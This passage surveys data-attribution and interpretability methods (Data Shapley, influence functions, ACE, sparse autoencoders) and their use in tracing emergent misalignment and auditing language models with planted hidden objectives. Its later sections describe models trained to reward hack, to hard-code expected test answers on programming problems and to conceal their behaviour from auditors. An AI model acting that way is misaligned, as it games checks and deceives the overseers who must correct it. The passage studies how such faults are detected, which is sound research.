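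Newer variants solve parts of the problem. Data Banzhaf weights every subset equally, which gives very small subsets little influence. Diehl and Wilson found that its rankings were much steadier than Shapley rankings when they changed the rule for small subsets, but about as unstable when they rescaled the metric or changed the penalty for false alarms. Beta Shapley uses different weights to reduce noise, according to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026). Both variants drop the condition that the shares add up to the whole. Distributional Shapley, which *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) develops, averages over datasets that might have come from the same source, so a score depends less on one fixed collection.

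Even an exact score can be a poor guide to selecting data. The two identical examples discussed earlier raise accuracy by 0.3, whether one or both are used, so they score 0.15 each. A different example that always raises accuracy by 0.12 scores 0.12. An engineer who had room for two examples and chose by score would pick the identical pair and get an accuracy of 0.80, while one of the pair plus the different example would give 0.92. This matters in practice because, as *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes, Data Shapley is becoming a standard tool for evaluating data quality, particularly in healthcare.

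### Cheaper estimates

Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model thousands of times. Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the scores during a single training run. Each step changes the parameters only slightly, so they can estimate how much each example in that step reduced the loss on a set of validation texts, and then add up the estimates. To a first approximation, example *z* earns this much at step *t*:

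η_t ∇L(z_val) · ∇L(z)

Here η_t is the size of the step. The result is positive when training on *z* pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps the model predict the validation text z_val. Wang and colleagues tried the method on a small GPT-2 model and found that about 16% of the training texts had negative scores. A new model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

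This version is almost as fast as ordinary training, but it doesn't account for how examples interact. Two copies of a text in the same step would each get full credit, so the method loses the main advantage of the Shapley value over simpler scores. A more exact version accounts for interactions within each step and takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

The validation texts must also exist before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticises. This is a serious problem for oversight because users often discover faults after a model's release. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate the scores later.

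Influence functions need no such preparation, but they are sensitive to small changes in the input, and their estimates for deep networks can also be noisy. They use only the finished model, which might hardly change if one example were removed from a huge training set. Wang and colleagues compared the methods by writing new texts on the same topics as particular training texts and checking how high each method ranked the originals among about 320,000 texts. Influence functions ranked them 292nd on average, and the single-run methods ranked them about 142nd and 146th. All of these are in the top 0.1%, so influence functions did worse but were still useful. But the test measures how well a method finds related texts, which may not be the ones that changed the model's behaviour.

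Retraining the model without the chosen examples is a more direct check. Park found that simple linear functions of the training data can accurately predict a deep network's outputs, so reliable attribution is possible in at least some settings.

### Tracing a language model's misbehaviour

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used retraining to study emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment happens when further training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a language model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and had another model judge its answers to 44 test questions. They then estimated each example's influence on the misaligned answers, deleted 20% of the examples and retrained the model, using 12 runs for each method of choosing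 what to delete.

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by a safety classifier | no significant change |

The influence scores therefore reflected a causal effect that the safety classifier missed. But deleting the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misbehaviour, and training on the least influential examples alone still misaligned the model, so a reviewer could not have traced the problem to a few examples. The most influential examples also differed between models, and scores from one model worked less well for filtering another's data.

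Bad data are harder to find when they are less obvious. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones, and its method found them with nearly 100% precision. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues set a harder test with closely matched secure and insecure code. They scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of the model's harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

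Reddy and colleagues also applied their method to a full post-training dataset of 939,343 examples, which took about an hour on eight high-end processors. When they removed the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe answers and trained models on the rest, the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training fell by up to 22%. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few reviewers would have suspected. So the method can reveal unexpected causes, although the overseer must know what fault to measure.

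However, attribution methods can give different results. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that standard influence functions favoured examples with similar syntax, while its own method, which uses a model's internal concepts, favoured examples closer in meaning to the unwanted behaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. A reviewer should therefore ask for results from more than one method, or for a retraining test.

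Other researchers trace misalignment to internal components. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared the sparse autoencoder features of well-behaved and misaligned versions of four open models. They chose about 30 suspicious features per model and strengthened each one in the well-behaved version. Only 20% of these features produced misalignment, but some had large effects. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that is normally active during attempts to bypass the model's restrictions made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad data. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

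Suppressing a different feature in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced misaligned answers from 17–28% to about 1%, though the test had only eight questions, with 30 answers to each. Suppressing the features that were best at producing misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can cause a behaviour may not be what caused it in a particular model.

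Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address this distinction by multiplying a feature's gradient by how far its activity was above average. This selects features that could have produced an answer and were active at the time. Strengthening or suppressing these features changed the model's behaviour more often than doing the same to features selected by comparing activity in two models. One feature, linked to provocative and outraged language, increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate agreement with users by 40%. The calculation is an approximation and, like a gradient saliency map, can miss an important feature where the gradient is close to zero.

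Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace harmful features to training data. They searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most strongly, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but training on computer-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The fact that a text strongly activates a harmful feature is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the behaviour.

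## Can automatically discovered concepts reveal faults nobody was looking for?

Shapley scores can only reveal faults that affect the chosen performance metric, and TCAV is limited to concepts that someone has thought to supply. Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to remove TCAV's limitation. The algorithm takes a trained image classifier and photographs of one class, and returns a ranked list of visual concepts without anyone labelling examples.

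### How ACE works

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class and cut up each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to capture whole objects, the medium ones parts of objects, and the small ones textures and colours. One class yields 7,250 segments.
2. Resize every segment to the network's usual input size, pass it through the network and record the activity at a late layer. Sort the segments into 25 clusters, so that those with similar activity end up together.
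3. Keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and drop the rest as outliers. Then drop the rare clusters. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and it originally had more than 50 segments, or if it originally had more than 100.
4. Give each surviving cluster to TCAV as its set of example pictures, and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

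For example, asphalt appears in almost all the police van photographs and forms a cluster. Grass that appears in only one photograph does not count as a concept of the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes, using the Inception-v3 network, and asked 30 people to judge the results. Participants correctly picked the odd one out of six image segments 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less about what the concepts were. When asked to describe a concept in one word, about 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference could matter to a reviewer, because a network that relies on faces may fail on a person seen from behind.

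To check that the top concepts mattered, Ghorbani's team erased them from 1,000 photographs the network had not trained on. Removing the top five made over 80% of the previously correct predictions wrong. Some errors may come from the erasing itself, since a photograph with pieces missing looks unlike the training data. But the reverse test also supports the ranking. The team pasted segments from a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image, and for 20 of the classes the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly.

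### What the basketball case supports

ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball". The collages suggested that jersey segments alone could be enough for the network to predict "basketball". Nobody had to suspect jerseys in advance, so ACE can reveal that a network relies on something a reviewer would not have thought to test.

A person still had to recognise the segments as jerseys, notice that their rank was odd and look through the training photographs to explain the ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues picked this example from their results, and it shows that such discoveries are possible. They did not plant known faults and count how many ACE found, so we can't tell from this example how often ACE would miss a fault.

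ACE may miss some faults because it works only with groups of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts may be hard to extract. If a classifier relied on the number of players, or on the ball being above someone's hands, no single segment would reveal it.

ACE also measures similarity by the network's activity, which may not match what people see. For example, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts. Grouping things that people would keep separate would be worse for oversight. If the network's activity hardly differs between a hospital's logo and other printed text, ACE may put the logo in a general cluster of lettering, where a reviewer could miss it.

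The rule against rare clusters may hide the faults that are hardest to find by ordinary testing. Suppose a coloured sticker appears in 5 of the 50 photographs and the three rounds of cutting produce 15 sticker segments. Even if they form a perfect cluster, ACE discards it because 5 photographs and 15 segments are both too few. The network might still change its answer whenever the sticker appears. This is an inference from the procedure, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not test it.

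Later methods have found common stickers of this kind. *S²COPE* (2026) examined 29,967 images of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. It produced concepts such as "green circular patch" without any labels for the patches. Researchers already knew about the patches, though, and the study used that knowledge to choose which concepts to filter out. Before filtering, adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant image made the classifier get it wrong 74.9% of the time. After filtering, this still happened 59.9% of the time.

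*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method intended to remove the need for human inspection as well. The method searches for internal features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased pictures. The published examples cover two ImageNet classes, "freight car" and "hummingbird", which is too few to tell how reliable the method is.

### A direct test with planted faults

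In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in models and checked whether explanations revealed them. Kim, who co-wrote the ACE paper, also co-wrote this study. The team used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the signal to clean images of other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images into the affected class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

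Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV, influence functions and four kinds of saliency map. The saliency maps highlighted a visible tag in faulty models, but also in normal ones. For the dog photographs, the researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. The plain gradient map scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the normal one, so a bright tag on the map was no evidence that the model used the tag.

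TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and normal models gave statistically indistinguishable results. Influence functions ranked more of the contaminated training images highly for a faulty model than for a normal one, but only if the reviewer chose a test image that contained the signal.

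The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for the faulty model.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about spurious signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
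| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV thus helped people who already knew what to look for, which supports Ghorbani's motive for building ACE. The result doesn't test ACE, because the researchers supplied TCAV's concepts. ACE might well have found the tag, since the tag appeared throughout the affected class. But the reviewer would have had to run ACE on the contaminated images.

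Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that Adebayo's measures were hard to interpret and not comparable between types of explanation. In one of their checks, saliency maps made of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal ones. Adebayo's own figures also raise some doubt. On clean hand X-rays, the gradient maps of faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. The maps therefore differed noticeably, yet the paper concludes that they would not alert a reviewer. That may still be right in practice, since a reviewer rarely has a normal copy of the model for comparison.

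Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different measure. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. They then used explanations from 70 of each to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on explanations from the rest. Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier was generally more accurate with saliency maps or influential examples than with a concept method called CME, which is also not ACE.

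The explanations therefore contained evidence of the fault, even where people could see nothing wrong. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, and a reviewer facing an unknown fault would not have such models. The pictures were also simple computer-generated shapes. The reply weakens Adebayo's numerical comparisons but not the experiment with 200 people.

### From image clusters to sparse autoencoders

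Sparse autoencoders also look for concepts without labels, and they can be applied to language models, where there are no image segments to cut out. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the two methods solve versions of the same problem:

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each row of A is the network's activity for one input, such as an image segment. The columns of V are patterns of activity that stand for concepts, and each row of U lists how much of each concept the input contains. ACE's clustering allows only one concept per segment, so each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A segment that shows both a jersey and a ball has to count as one or the other. A sparse autoencoder allows several concepts at once, up to some limit.

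ACE's restriction has a benefit as well as a drawback. In one network, Fel and colleagues compared its clustering with the method used by the later tool *CRAFT* (2022), which lets concepts mix. Clustering reproduced the network's activity less accurately, with an error of 0.66 against 0.57, but its concepts changed less between different sets of photographs.

*CRAFT* credits ACE as an inspiration, but *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) traces sparse autoencoders to image research from 2011, eight years before ACE. The two approaches share an aim and some mathematics, but this history is no reason to think one came from the other.

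### Do sparse autoencoders find faults that simpler methods miss?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. It compared them mainly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on a language model's internal activity. Adding sparse autoencoders to a researcher's set of tools slightly lowered average performance, and they did not help when data were scarce or labels were noisy.

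Peng and colleagues object that these tasks all start from a known concept. A sparse autoencoder discards some information when it rebuilds the model's activity, so a probe on the original activity has an advantage. They argue that the autoencoder's strength is listing concepts nobody has specified, which a search for unknown faults also requires.

Kantamneni and colleagues did find faults this way. One dataset was supposed to test whether a model could distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation did well on it because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the simpler method could have led them to the same fault.

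A second case is more favourable to sparse autoencoders. One feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct. A linear probe also picked out such sentences, but the feature was considerably more accurate on examples where the combined output of three language models contradicted the dataset's label.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, had a similar experience when they tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data, and sparse autoencoders did worse. However, through one autoencoder feature, the researchers noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They were not sure they would have noticed this with probes alone, although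 they accepted that Kantamneni's approach might have worked. They gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but still considered them useful for investigating puzzling failures.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disagreed with part of this assessment in a discussion of the results. Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better classifiers, so the probing tests are weak evidence of how well it finds concepts. Marks also estimated that discovering unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. Marks attributed most of the rest to controlling a known problem when no available data separate it from the behaviour people want.

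### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Planting a hidden objective in a language model is a more realistic test, because auditors must find it without knowing what it is. Marks and co-workers ran such an experiment in 2025, using an objective that involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

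The success depended heavily on access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that interpretability tools helped auditors win earlier versions of this game by letting them trace odd behaviour back to that data. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning without looking inside the model, also worked well for this. An outside reviewer without the training data could use neither method.

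Anthropic tried a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, on a model whose single hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, and a second component tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Build Fast with AI, a company blog, reports that auditors without the training data found the motive in fewer than 3% of trials with other interpretability tools and in 12–15% with the new one. That is an improvement, but at least 85% of the audits with the new tool still failed.

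Descriptions in plain language are easier to read than lists of features, but they can be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description carries information about the model's activity, not that a reader could tell a true account of the model's processing from a false one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, but found that training the autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks.

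*AuditBench* offers the broadest comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
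| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. For one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because features related to regulation prompted the agent to ask about it. Two of the input-output tools succeeded 15 times out of 16 on the same model.

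The agent sometimes missed a fault even when a tool gave it the right evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might use such clues better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between having evidence and using it could narrow. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training not to confess it. On these models, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

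Researchers planted all these faults by training the models further on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted this way may leave clearer internal traces than faults that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without planting any differences. They gave both versions the same 1,000 user prompts and looked for systematic differences in the answers. One method asked a language model to describe the differences, and the other ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder. Both methods found an undocumented change. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers,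 up from 0.7% in the older one. The language model reported greater use of tables, while the sparse autoencoder identified the characters used to draw them.

The two methods also performed about equally well on models with planted behaviours. Both failed to discover that a model assumed its users were women, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have found it.
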